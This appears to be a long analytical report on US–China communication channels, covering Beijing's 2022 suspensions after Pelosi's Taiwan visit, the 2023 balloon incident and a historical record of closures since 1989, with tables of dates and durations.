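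Jacob Stokes, an analyst at a Washington think-tank, said the cancelled military talks were the lower-level ones, which are more scripted and build understanding gradually, while the channels between leaders, national security advisers, defence ministers and chiefs of staff were all "possibly still functioning" (Xue (2022), in *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*). The caution was warranted, because early in 2023 Kirby complained that the diplomatic lines were open and the military ones were not, as Magnier reported. That August a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, insisted that military communication "has not stopped", as his colleague Tan Kefei had earlier in the year. Wu also confirmed that China had taken part in a conference of defence chiefs that the United States had helped to host in Fiji (South China Morning Post's *China spells out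 ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*). Shattuck overstates the effect of the three cancellations when he writes that they kept defence leaders from communicating for years. They removed the routine meetings, but the unanswered calls did more to cut off the leaders.

### How the climate talks came back

Kerry and Xie never completely lost contact. At COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt in November 2022, they met at least three times in the first few days (Bearak and Friedman, 2022, *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*). Kerry was careful to call these talks informal. He had said in October that only Biden and Xi could restart the formal ones (E&E News, *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks*).

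The two presidents met in Bali, Indonesia, on 14 November, their first in-person meeting in three years. The White House announced that they had agreed to "empower key senior officials" to keep communicating on climate change and other subjects. Within days the envoys were holding formal talks, and by 19 November Xie was calling them "very constructive" (Agence France-Presse's *China's climate envoy praises constructive US talks* (2022)). No American concession is on record. In its account of the Bali meeting, China promised only to work with the United States for the success of COP27, and did not explicitly announce climate talks outside the conference (S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022)). The date when the envoys resumed formal talks is therefore firm, but the date for the working group beneath them is less certain.

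The Bali meeting did not help restore the military talks. In late 2022 Tan was still telling Washington to "match words with deeds" and remove the obstacles to better relations between the two militaries, the South China Morning Post reported. The dispute over a Chinese balloon in early 2023 set the talks back further.

### Woodside and after

The other closures lasted until a second summit. Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 (Chinese texts call it the San Francisco meeting). According to the American summary, which Shattuck quotes, the leaders welcomed the resumption of counternarcotics cooperation, high-level military contacts, the defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings, and said that phone calls between theatre commanders would resume too. They also agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI.

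Drug control is the only field in which Washington visibly gave something to restore cooperation. It lifted sanctions on the Institute of Forensic Science, a Chinese police body that it had punished for complicity in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Brookings' *US-China relations* describes this as a "long-desired, visible concession" and the one that China received in return for renewed cooperation. Wang Wenbin gave a similar account on 22 December, saying that the American side had lifted the sanctions, the Chinese side had acted against fentanyl and its precursors, and the two countries' drug authorities were resuming regular communication (CGTN (2023)).

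It is not clear which side acted first. The White House officials said that China had sent a new notice to its chemical companies immediately after the presidents met, but Brookings writes that Chinese regulators were already warning companies before the summit. The officials also said that China had closed some companies and blocked some payment accounts, its first such action against sellers of these chemicals since 2017. The joint working group on drugs met in Beijing on 30 January 2024.

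The military channels came back one at a time. General C.Q. Brown, Milley's successor, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in December 2023. Defence officials then met at the Pentagon on 8–9 January, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024), and naval and air officers met in Honolulu on 3–4 April. The theatre commanders, Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command and General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command, did not speak by video until September, ten months after their presidents had agreed on such calls. Global Times' *Theater commanders of Chinese, US militaries hold talks* (2024) pointed out that, with this call, all the military channels promised at the summit were working.

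Law enforcement talks resumed with less ceremony. Wang Xiaohong, China's minister of public security, and Alejandro Mayorkas, the US homeland security secretary, spoke by video on 10 January 2024 and met in Vienna on 18 February. According to Pacific Forum, their subjects in Vienna included fentanyl and online child sexual exploitation. Wang also made demands, including that the US end visa restrictions on certain Chinese institutions and officials and remove China from its list of major drug source countries (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to implement consensus of San Francisco summit* (2024)).

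Neither government announced at the time that repatriation cooperation had resumed. A private group that tracks deportation flights spotted a jet of a type that usually seats 14 landing in Shenyang, in north-eastern China, on 30 March 2024. The Associated Press could not establish when cooperation had resumed, and some deportees may have travelled earlier on commercial flights.

The table counts from 5 August 2022 and rounds to the nearest month.

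| Channel | Beijing's term | First known contact afterwards | Months closed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | Mid-November 2022, formal talks at COP27 | 3 | Bali meeting |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | 8–9 January 2024, Washington | 17 | Woodside; call between top officers |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | 30 January 2024, first working group meeting | 18 | Woodside; sanctions lifted on the forensic institute |
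| Transnational crime | Suspended | 18 February 2024, ministers in Vienna | 18 | Woodside; ministers' video call |
| Repatriation | Suspended | 30 March 2024, deportation flight | 20 at most | Woodside; contact between ministers |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | 3–4 April 2024, Honolulu | 20 | Woodside; defence policy talks |
| Theatre commanders' call | Cancelled | 10 September 2024, Beijing time | 25 | Woodside; other military talks |
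| Criminal legal assistance | Suspended | No dated restoration | Unknown | Woodside; results claimed on "individual cases" by September 2024 |

Several of these dates depend on what counts as a restoration. The drug authorities were already in regular contact by December 2023, and counting that contact would take a month off the figure for counternarcotics. Counting the ministers' video call in January would also take a month off the figure for transnational crime. The entry on legal assistance relies on Wang Xiaohong's remark on 25 September 2024 that the two sides had achieved results in drug control, repatriation and "cooperation on individual cases" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to maintain communication on law enforcement* (2024)). The quoted phrase may refer to legal assistance or to ordinary police work.

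Beijing's wording in 2022 did not predict which channels would reopen first. The defence policy talks, which it had "cancelled", resumed before three of the forms of cooperation it had only "suspended". The timing of summits was a much better predictor. No channel reopened until the presidents had met, and five reopened within five months of the Woodside summit.

### Why these eight?

Shattuck argues that Beijing chose fields important to the Biden administration because it understood that closing them would hurt the United States more than China. Fentanyl and climate change were both priorities for Biden, and Washington had long asked for more military contact. The trade talks, from which China wanted lower tariffs, stayed open. The Chinese embassy in London came close to admitting this reasoning when it complained that the Americans were damaging China's core interests while "asking for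 China's cooperation where they need it" (China Daily's *US urged to 'stop making excuses' on climate* (2022)).

The list does not fit this account perfectly. Legal assistance and transnational crime were not among Biden's top priorities. If Beijing had wanted to withhold what Washington valued most, it could have refused the meeting in Bali. It had also already let much of the drug cooperation lapse, so there was little left to suspend. How little China would lose probably explains more of the list than how much the United States valued each channel. Beijing gave up meetings that it regarded as favours to the Americans and kept the contacts it needed for its own purposes, including trade and a leaders' summit. It also had an audience at home. Xi was expecting a third term at a Communist Party congress later that year, the economy was struggling, and the party had been encouraging nationalism.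 A list of eight measures was easy to publish and showed that audience that Beijing had responded.

Shattuck warns that Washington's wish for AI talks puts them at "immense risk of suspension" if an American politician acts in support of Taiwan. Judging by 2022, the risk would be greatest if Beijing also thought it had little to lose by stopping them.

### Did suspending the climate talks hurt everyone?

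Kerry said that the suspension "doesn't punish the United States" but punishes the world, especially developing countries. He also said, "No country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences" (*U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*).

The embassy in London answered that "the US cannot represent the whole world", and that China would keep its own targets and continue to take part in the UN negotiations. Xie also criticized the United States for repudiating the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in 2001, leaving the Paris Agreement in 2020 before rejoining, and sanctioning Chinese solar companies. This is a fair reply to a lecture on responsibility, but it does not answer Kerry's question of whether stopping the talks would slow work on climate change.

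A 2014 deal between Obama and Xi had prepared the way for the Paris Agreement, and another US–China deal in 2021 had eased the UN conference in Glasgow. John Podesta, a former adviser to Obama, told E&E News that the lack of serious dialogue between the two largest emitters would make the next negotiation "all that much more difficult". Borenstein and Larson (2022) report in *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key* that other experts hoped measures already under way in both countries would matter more than talks.

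The damage from suspending the climate talks was probably small, mainly because the suspension was short. The two governments lost three months of preparation for COP27, and the work they had agreed on in 2021 was delayed, but neither dropped its emissions targets. The damage would have been harder to dismiss if the climate talks had stayed closed as long as the military ones. Chinese and American officials also meet in a UN forum on climate change whatever the state of their relations. Naval and air crews had no equivalent place to discuss their near-collisions, so in that respect the loss of the maritime safety meetings was more serious, although Kerry's complaint got more attention.

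### Did the measures change American conduct on Taiwan?

There is little sign that the closures deterred the United States. On the day they were announced, Kirby said that the United States would "not be deterred" from operating in the western Pacific or supporting Taiwan. Within three weeks the governor of Indiana, Eric Holcomb, was in Taiwan for trade talks, according to a disapproving Global Times article in IDSA's *China Sylloge* (2022).

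Beijing reopened all its military channels without getting the change in US policy that it had demanded. Its own complaints are good evidence of this, since it had no reason to exaggerate its failure. About a year after the visit, Wu Qian was still protesting that the United States sold arms to Taiwan and sent ships and aircraft close to China, according to China Daily. At the Pentagon in January 2024, American officials told their Chinese visitors that these operations would continue. In September 2024, the month the theatre commanders finally spoke, Beijing froze the assets of nine companies over another arms sale to Taiwan (Institute for the Study of War, *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, September 27, 2024*).

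One piece of counterevidence is that Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei. Fear of another crisis may have influenced that choice, but the missiles and warships Beijing used after Pelosi's visit are a more likely cause of such fear than the meetings it cancelled at the same time.

The measures won Beijing a concession. Washington wanted Chinese help against fentanyl, so it lifted the sanctions it had imposed on the forensic institute over Xinjiang. The suspension gave Beijing leverage over a narrow, practical matter that an American administration could settle by itself. It gave Beijing very little leverage over Taiwan, where Congress has its own policy and any president who gave way would suffer politically at home.

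## The 2023 case: the balloon, a postponed visit and an unanswered call

In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and within two days each government had turned down a conversation with the other. Washington first postponed Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. Beijing then refused a call that Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, requested just after an American fighter shot the balloon down. Neither government announced a suspension, and the regular military talks had been closed since August 2022.

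### From Alaska to South Carolina

The balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January, crossed into Canada and reached the continental United States on 31 January, according to Defense Department officials at the Senate Appropriations Committee's 9 February hearing, *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (2023). Aides briefed President Biden on 31 January. The next day, according to the *Statement From Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III*, Biden authorised the military to bring the balloon down as soon as it could without undue risk to people below. The balloon was up to 200 feet tall and carried a load about the size of a regional jet, so commanders preferred to wait until it was over water.

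The public learned of the balloon on Thursday 2 February. The Pentagon gave reporters less than an hour's notice of a briefing, according to the Washington Examiner's *China expresses surprise as 'spy balloon' floating over Montana casts shadow* (2023). By then it was over Montana, where the United States keeps about 150 nuclear missile silos.

China acknowledged that the balloon was its own at 21:32 on Friday in Beijing, 8:32 a.m. in Washington. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023) described it as a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that westerly winds had carried far off course, and said that China "regrets the unintended entry". The statement did not prevent Blinken from postponing his trip later that day, hours before he was due to leave. His officials said they had noted China's statement.

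On Saturday 4 February an F-22 shot the balloon down about six miles off the coast of South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined, according to Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing*. The Pentagon disclosed the refusal on 7 February, and Beijing confirmed it two days later.

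### Each side's reasons

Blinken gave his reasons to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, by telephone. He called the balloon's presence irresponsible and a clear violation of US sovereignty and international law that had "undermined the purpose of the trip", according to a State Department summary carried by NEWS.am. An American official quoted in Semafor's *Blinken cancels visit to China* gave the more practical reason that the balloon would have "significantly narrowed the agenda". Another said the administration had consulted Congress and concluded that "the conditions are not right at this moment" (DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023)). On 14 February Blinken told NPR he would go only when "China demonstrates that it wants to engage in a responsible manner", as Michigan Public reported.

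This is close to the language Beijing normally uses about sincerity and the right atmosphere. In June Austin told the Singapore conference that dialogue was not a reward, but in February his government had made a visit depend on China's behaviour.

Publicity probably mattered as much as the intrusion in the decision to postpone Blinken's trip. Biden had known about the balloon for at least two days before the Pentagon disclosed it, and the trip was still going ahead. The administration postponed the trip the day after the disclosure, while Republicans, including Donald Trump, were demanding that the military shoot the balloon down. American officials also said that the military had failed to notice at least four earlier balloons that approached or crossed the country. Intelligence agencies identified them only later, so they caused no public row, and there was no visit to postpone.

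Beijing took the postponement calmly. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said on Saturday morning that neither side had ever announced a visit and that it respected the American decision. It also noted that the two presidents had agreed in Bali to maintain contact at all levels, so for about a day China was the side publicly arguing for contact.

The shootdown changed that. The ministry called it "a clear overreaction" and noted that the Pentagon itself had said the balloon posed no physical threat to people on the ground (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023)). Tan Kefei, the defence ministry spokesman, then said China had refused the call because the United States, by attacking a civilian airship, had "set a bad precedent" and failed to establish the atmosphere the two militaries needed for dialogue. He added that China reserved the right to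 use "necessary means" in similar situations (Jiang (2023), in *China rejects US' phone call proposal*). An American general, Lieutenant General Douglas Sims, raised a related worry, telling the senators that "once you take a shot you can't get it back" and that other countries might apply the same precedent to the United States.

Washington postponed a visit and Beijing refused a military call, but their diplomats kept talking by telephone. Jedidiah Royal, a Pentagon official, told the Senate Appropriations Committee that American diplomats had contacted the Chinese while the balloon was in the air, and again after the shootdown to explain what the United States was doing and why. Beijing's refusal was more serious than Washington's postponement, because a call about the use of force is most useful in the first hours, while a visit can wait a few months without losing much of its use. However,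 Washington had made the refusal easier to justify by postponing the visit first.

### A weather craft or a surveillance craft?

The American evidence that the balloon was built for spying is fairly strong. Officials said photographs from U-2 reconnaissance planes showed equipment that could collect signals, and they linked the balloon to a military programme that had targeted more than 40 countries, according to PBS's *Pentagon holds news briefing as new information revealed on Chinese balloon*. In late June, The Japan Times (2023) summarised media reports that a preliminary American analysis had found American off-the-shelf equipment mixed with Chinese gear for taking photographs and video. Beijing never accepted any of this, and said that the United States had flown balloons over China more than ten times, which Blinken flatly denied.

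It is much less clear whether Beijing meant to send the balloon over Montana. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded the forces that tracked it, said two days after the shootdown that its path was "purposely built" and that it could manoeuvre to catch the winds it needed (Erickson (2023), in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*). But by the end of June Biden had said that it was blown off course, according to *Pentagon Says Chinese Balloon Did Not Collect Data While Over US*, an article on an anti-war news site. A surveillance balloon can also be blown off course, so each government may have been partly right.

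Levine and Freeman thought the most likely explanation was poor coordination in Beijing. Xi would have approved the balloon programme in general, but the branch of the military that ran it would have set the schedule, apparently without regard to Blinken's visit. They pointed to 2011, when the Chinese military tested a stealth fighter while the US defence secretary was in the country, which apparently surprised Chinese civilian officials. Their account is plausible and explains the timing better than the idea that Xi, who wanted the visit, risked it for intelligence of little value. It is still an inference, because no Chinese official has described how the flight came about.

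The Pentagon also revised its public account of the balloon. Officials had first said that the balloon had not sent data back to Beijing, but left open whether it had gathered any (Army Times' *Chinese spy balloon did not collect, transmit data over the US* (2023)). On 29 June a spokesman, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said that the balloon was capable of collecting intelligence but "did not collect while it was transiting the United States". He partly credited American countermeasures, which had included covering up certain facilities. Even so, Beijing may still have sent the balloon to spy, and the flight violated American airspace whatever its purpose.

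This assessment took almost five months to become public. Both governments had made their decisions about contact within about two days of the Pentagon's first briefing, when the balloon was still in the air or its wreckage was under water. An AI incident could present the same difficulty, since investigators may need months to establish whether a system malfunctioned or someone directed it.

### From Munich to Vienna

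Blinken and Wang met on 18 February at the Munich Security Conference. It was the first high-level meeting since the shootdown and took place at an undisclosed location away from the press, according to DW's *Top US, Chinese diplomats hold talks amid 'spy balloon' spat* (2023). Blinken said that such an incident must never happen again, and Wang told the Americans to change course. The Chinese newspaper Global Times stressed that this was an "unofficial engagement" that the Americans had requested (Chen and Wan, *US urged to show sincerity to fix US-China relations*, 2023). That description allowed Beijing to hold the meeting without seeming to forgive the United States.

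Rescheduling the visit was harder. In April the Financial Times reported that China would not agree to a new date without knowing what Washington would do with the FBI's findings on the wreckage. The article, which Today in the Markets reposted as *China stalls Blinken's Beijing visit over 'spy balloon' concerns*, cites four people familiar with the negotiations. Beijing feared the findings might come out while Blinken was in China. Three people said that Qin Gang, by then foreign minister, had raised the investigation with American visitors in March.

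A Chinese official partly confirmed this to Reuters, saying that Beijing had told Washington it did not want the FBI to release details, and that a visit would be more likely if Washington shelved the issue (Martina (2023), in *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*). Two other sources said the FBI had been expected to release a report in mid-April. The State Department replied that it had never discussed the matter with the FBI.

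The reports are good evidence that Beijing wanted the findings kept quiet and that this held up the visit. They do not establish that this concern was the main cause of the delay, or that Washington suppressed a report in exchange for a visit date. Beijing was also annoyed by Kevin McCarthy's April meeting with Taiwan's president, and it was in no hurry. "In many ways, we are more eager for this visit than they are," Dennis Wilder, a former White House adviser on Asia, told the Financial Times.

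That eagerness seems to have led Washington to delay other measures against China. Two days after the shootdown, Rick Waters, who led the State Department's China office, emailed staff to put off planned measures unrelated to the balloon. Martina found that these included sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and tighter export rules for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and that many were still on hold in May. The department had already delayed the Xinjiang sanctions in January because they fell too close to Blinken's original visit. A senior official said that such steps needed careful sequencing. Craig Singleton, a China specialist at a Washington think-tank, said that the restraint "strengthens China's hand". This suggests that the prospect of a meeting gave Beijing some leverage before it had refused anything, and that Beijing kept it until the new visit had a date.

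The larger breakthrough came in Vienna on 10 and 11 May, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang for more than eight hours. Neither government had announced the meeting beforehand. End (2023) wrote that the meeting ended "an unofficial pause in high-level contacts". The US national security adviser and China's top foreign policy official had last met through this channel in June 2022, in Luxembourg, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023). In Vienna, the two men discussed Taiwan and Russia's war in Ukraine, and agreed to keep the channel going. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Holds a Meeting with Assistant to the US President* (2023) said they had discussed how to "remove obstacles" and stop relations from deteriorating. A private meeting between two senior advisers suited both governments because neither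 had to explain publicly why conditions were now right.

### The sanctions on Li Shangfu

Contacts between the two armed forces did not recover when others did. In April a Pentagon spokesman said that China was still declining requests to talk from Defense Secretary Austin, the chairman of the joint chiefs and the American commander in the Indo-Pacific. Michael Chase, the Pentagon's top China official, who had visited Taiwan in February, could not get a meeting with his Chinese counterpart in Washington.

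Austin hoped to meet China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, at the Singapore conference in early June, according to Axios' *Sullivan meets with China's top diplomat as U.S. seeks to reopen communication* (2023). Both men attended, but Beijing refused a formal meeting, citing American sanctions on Li. Washington had imposed the sanctions in 2018, when Li ran the Chinese military's equipment department, over purchases of Russian arms.

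The US sanctions on Li appear to have been at most part of the reason Beijing refused to talk in June 2023. It had already refused the call to his predecessor, Wei, in February, when it blamed the shootdown instead. Beijing also knew the sanctions would be a problem when it made Li defence minister in March, because they were already about four and a half years old. It still had some grounds for objecting to talks with a government that was punishing its representative.

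Lifting the sanctions on Li would have tested whether Beijing meant what it said. Washington kept them in place, presumably because lifting them would have looked like a concession made to get a meeting. The dispute ended only when Li lost his post later that year. Austin spoke to Li's successor, Dong Jun, in April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call*. The two countries' defence ministers had last held talks about 17 months earlier, in November 2022, when Austin met Wei in Cambodia.

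Blinken arrived in Beijing on 18 June 2023, 135 days after he postponed the trip, as the first secretary of state to visit in five years. Relations were still tense. A few days earlier Qin had rebuked him by telephone, according to Axios' *Blinken will make long-delayed China trip this week* (2023). No apology from either side is on record. The military channels were not restored until the Woodside summit in November.

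### Why nobody took the call

The call Austin requested on 4 February was the kind for which governments build military hotlines. US forces had just destroyed a Chinese balloon, and Washington wanted to explain why. Ryder said that lines between the two militaries were "particularly important in moments like this" (The Washington Times (2023)). Beijing decided that its defence minister should not talk to Austin, and there is no sign that the equipment failed.

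Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* thought that the refusal revealed basic differences in how the two governments see crisis management, and that future tensions could grow into bigger crises because the two sides lack channels they both trust. The refused call seems to have done little harm, but the incident is a weak test of that fear, because the balloon had no crew, its wreckage lay in American waters, and diplomats had already told Beijing why the United States shot it down.

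A collision between crewed aircraft would be a harder case. Levine and Freeman mention that in December 2022 a Chinese fighter came within 20 feet of an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. If the two aircraft had collided, ships from both navies might have been searching the same water within hours, and their commanders would have needed to know what the other side was about to do. Diplomats could have passed messages, but more slowly than military officers and with less knowledge of where the ships were.

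The Defense Telephone Link had worked in the autumn of 2020, when American officials used it to deny rumours of an attack. Beijing had good reason to listen then, because the callers were offering reassurance and had not just offended it. In February 2023 Beijing was protesting against an American use of force, and a friendly-looking call between ministers would have undercut the protest. A line that needs political permission can therefore fail in the crises it was built for, because the event that makes the call urgent also gives one government a reason to refuse it.

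## The longer US–China record: incidents that closed channels and incidents that did not

The closures of 2014, 2022 and 2023 belong to a longer series that the United States began in 1989. Since then, one government or the other has closed, cancelled, refused or put off official contact at least sixteen times because of an incident. Neither government closed any channels over other incidents in the same period, including a missile crisis.

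Most of the dates up to 2014 come from Kan, whose report for Congress includes a chronology of military contacts and confrontations from 1993 onwards. The table counts each government's response as a separate closure, so the balloon incident counts twice. Durations are in months, from the closure to the next talks or visit of the kind that had stopped.

| Date | Trigger | Closed by | What closed | Months |
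|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Killing of protesters in Beijing | US | Military contacts; high-level exchanges | 53 (military) |
| May 1995 | US visa for Taiwan's president | China | A senior officer's visit, cut short | 3 |
| May 1999 | Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | China | Military contacts; arms control talks | 9 |
| May 2001 | Aircraft collision near Hainan | US | Ship visits; most other military contacts | 19 |
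| October 2007 | Taiwan arms sales | China | Yearly maritime safety meeting | 4 |
| October 2008 | Taiwan arms sales | China | Some military exchanges; nonproliferation talks | 5 |
| January 2010 | Taiwan arms sales | China | Some military exchanges; security talks | 8 |
| September 2011 | Taiwan arms sales | China | A US commander's visit; two exercises | 9 |
| May 2014 | Indictment of five officers | China | Cyber working group | 18 |
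| May 2018 | Chinese build-up in the South China Sea | US | Invitation to a naval exercise | Not restored by 2024 |
| September 2018 | US sanctions over Russian arms | China | Joint staff dialogue | Not restored by 2022 |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China | Eight military and civilian channels | 18 (median) |
| February 2023 | The balloon; its shooting down | US; China | Blinken's visit; defence ministers' call | 4; 14 |
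| July 2024 | Taiwan arms sales | China | Arms control talks | Unknown |
| November 2024 | Taiwan arms sales | China | Defence ministers' meeting | 10 |

### Closures after loss of life

On 5 June 1989, a day after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, President George H.W. Bush suspended arms sales and military contacts. On 20 June he also suspended "all high-level exchanges of government officials" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989).

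The ban seems to have grown wider than the secretary of state, James Baker, intended. ADST (2014), an oral history archive of American diplomacy, published an interview with Richard Solomon, a State Department official at the time. Solomon said Baker wanted to cancel one visit to China, by the commerce secretary, but used the phrase "no high-level exchanges", which the press and Congress took to mean all contact with Chinese leaders.

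The administration had tried to keep its measures easy to reverse. Officials took care to say that they were "suspending" contacts, not severing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Easing Sanctions on China*. High-level contact returned quickly. In December 1989 two senior aides spent 25 hours in talks in Beijing. *Assessing the Renewed U.S. Contact with China* (Brick, 1989) noted that both critics and supporters of Bush condemned the trip. The military measures lasted much longer. Congress wrote the ban on arms sales into law in February 1990, and it was still in force when Kan's report appeared in 2014. Military contacts resumed only in November 1993, under a new president.

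In May 1999, American-led NATO forces killed Chinese citizens when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which they had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply building. President Clinton apologised, but China suspended military contacts, put off talks on arms control and human rights, and kept US Navy ships out of Hong Kong until September. Some contact continued. Two days after the bombing, a Chinese delegation that included army officers arrived in the United States to discuss air traffic control, and later visited an air force base in California. In July, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million in compensation for the casualties. Senior defence talks resumed in January 2000.

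After American and Chinese military planes collided in April 2001, the United States cut back military contacts. The Chinese pilot had died and Beijing was demanding an apology, but China had also detained the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. A Pentagon memo of 30 April set out a complete suspension of military contacts. The White House objected, so the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, instead approved contacts case by case and stopped visits by American ships and aircraft. He let talks on avoiding collisions go ahead, and officers from both sides met in Guam in September 2001. President George W. Bush hosted Jiang Zemin at his Texas ranch in October 2002. A US warship next visited mainland China in November, and the yearly defence talks resumed in December.

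The 2001 crisis also showed how little a personal connection could do. Admiral Joseph Prueher had visited China in 1997 as the American commander in the Pacific, and an officer wrote after the visit that if there were another crisis, Prueher "now has the phone number". Prueher was ambassador in Beijing when the aircraft collided. In the immediate aftermath, neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Chinese military answered or returned his calls.

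### Arms sales to Taiwan

Six of the sixteen closures followed American arms sales to Taiwan. Four of those six came between 2007 and 2011. All four were partial, and Beijing chose carefully what to stop.

In the autumn of 2007, China refused to hold the yearly maritime safety meeting. In November it received the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, and agreed to a defence hotline. Later that month it turned away an American aircraft carrier whose crew had planned to meet their families in Hong Kong for Thanksgiving, and two minesweepers whose crews wanted to refuel before a storm. Senior defence talks still went ahead in Washington in December.

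In January 2010, Beijing threatened four kinds of retaliation for US arms sales to Taiwan, including postponing some military exchanges and security talks between deputy ministers. A US deputy secretary of state had to postpone his February visit to Beijing, but only until early March. Three weeks after the arms sales were announced, Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, said he knew of no military activity already under way that had been called off. An American carrier visited Hong Kong in February. In May, the US Pacific commander attended the Strategic and Economic Dialogue in Beijing, where Chinese officers complained to him about the arms sales.

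The 2011 closure was even smaller. China postponed a visit by the US Pacific commander, a tour by the US Army Band and two joint exercises, but still held the annual defence talks that December.

Kan suggests that Washington made these disputes worse by how it announced the sales. Presidents Bush and Obama each held back pending sales, then notified Congress of them all on a single day. The delay could lead Beijing to hope for a change of policy, and the joint notification then gave it one large event to protest against.

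It is often doubtful that the arms sales were the real reason. In June 2010, China declined to host Gates, and Chinese officials and others cited the January sales as the reason. But South Korea had just announced that China's ally North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship, so a visit would have been awkward anyway. China's defence minister later attributed the problem to timing.

The suspension of arms control talks in July 2024 raises the same doubt. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington had approved four arms packages for Taiwan, worth a little over $1 billion in total, since the single round of talks the previous November. It approved two of them, in December and February, while Beijing was reopening its military channels after the Woodside summit, and the reopening continued.

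The talks had produced little. The November meeting was the first formal dialogue on nuclear arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. In January 2024, a White House official was still urging China to respond to American ideas for reducing risks, according to a report carried by SpaceWar. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, argues that disappointment with earlier official and unofficial talks may have contributed to China's decision. The State Department responded that the decision "undermines strategic stability" and said it remained open to practical steps to reduce risk.

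In November 2024, China's defence minister declined to meet Lloyd Austin at a conference in Laos. Robertson reports that Beijing again cited arms sales. The previous month, Washington had approved the sale of radars worth up to $828 million and air defences worth up to $1.16 billion. A senior American official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had given a series of other reasons in recent years. Xi had met Biden in Peru days earlier, so Beijing kept the presidents' channel open while refusing the ministers' meeting. The two countries' defence ministers next spoke in September 2025, after Austin had left office.

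### The two breaks of 2018

In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to Rim of the Pacific, a large naval exercise held near Hawaii every two years, citing China's placement of weapons on disputed islands in the South China Sea. China had first taken part in 2014, when it also sent an uninvited spy ship, Kan records. The exercise brought the two navies' officers together, though it was not strictly a dialogue channel. The US defence secretary, James Mattis, still visited Beijing that June. In August, Congress set conditions in law for any future invitation. As in 1989, this made a closure by the executive harder to undo.

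China's cancellation of the joint staff dialogue in September 2018 is the only closure in the table that mainly followed sanctions. Beijing cited the same sanctions again in June 2023, when it refused a meeting between Li Shangfu and Austin. Unlike a visit or an arms sale, a sanction stays in force, so the side that objects to it can keep citing it as a reason to refuse talks.

### Incidents that closed little or nothing

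The next table lists thirteen comparable incidents after which neither government announced the closure of a channel.

| Date | Incident | Answer | Contact that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Chinese missile launches near Taiwan | US sent two aircraft carriers | US defence health official's visit to China |
| March 2009 | Chinese ships harassed a US Navy survey ship, the Impeccable | US sent a destroyer as escort | US Navy chief's visit in April |
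| August 2014 | Dangerous Chinese interception of a US Navy plane | US protested | Two military agreements in November |
| June 2015 | Theft of US personnel records disclosed | China denied responsibility | Strategic and Economic Dialogue that month |
| December 2018 | US charged two hackers linked to Chinese intelligence | China denied it and protested | Trade talks in January |
| August 2019 | $8 billion sale of fighters to Taiwan | China threatened sanctions on companies | Trade talks in October |
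| February 2020 | US charged four Chinese army officers with hacking | China denied it | Defence ministers' call in March |
| October 2020 | Taiwan arms sales | China announced sanctions on arms makers | Crisis communication talks the same week |
| July 2021 | US and allies blamed China for hacking Microsoft email servers | China denied it | US deputy secretary of state's visit a week later |
| March 2024 | US charged seven hackers | China denied it | Maritime safety meeting in April |
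| September 2024 | Taiwan arms sale | China froze nine companies' assets | Theatre commanders' call that month |
| Autumn 2024 | Intrusions into US telecoms companies | China denied it | Presidents' meeting in Peru |
| December 2025 | $11.1 billion Taiwan arms package | China imposed sanctions and held exercises | Trade truce continued |

The missile crisis of 1996 was probably the most dangerous of these. Between 8 and 15 March, China fired four ballistic missiles into waters near two of Taiwan's ports, and Washington announced it was sending two aircraft carriers. Kan's diary shows that from 9 to 17 March an American assistant secretary of defence for health was in China, where he and a Chinese general signed a memorandum on medical exchanges. A severe crisis does not automatically stop official contact, at least on subjects as far from the dispute as military medicine.

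An open channel isn't necessarily useful, though. By the time of the 2009 confrontation over the Impeccable, the defence hotline had existed for about a year and the two militaries had used it to arrange earthquake relief, but Gates told reporters he had not used it to discuss the confrontation.

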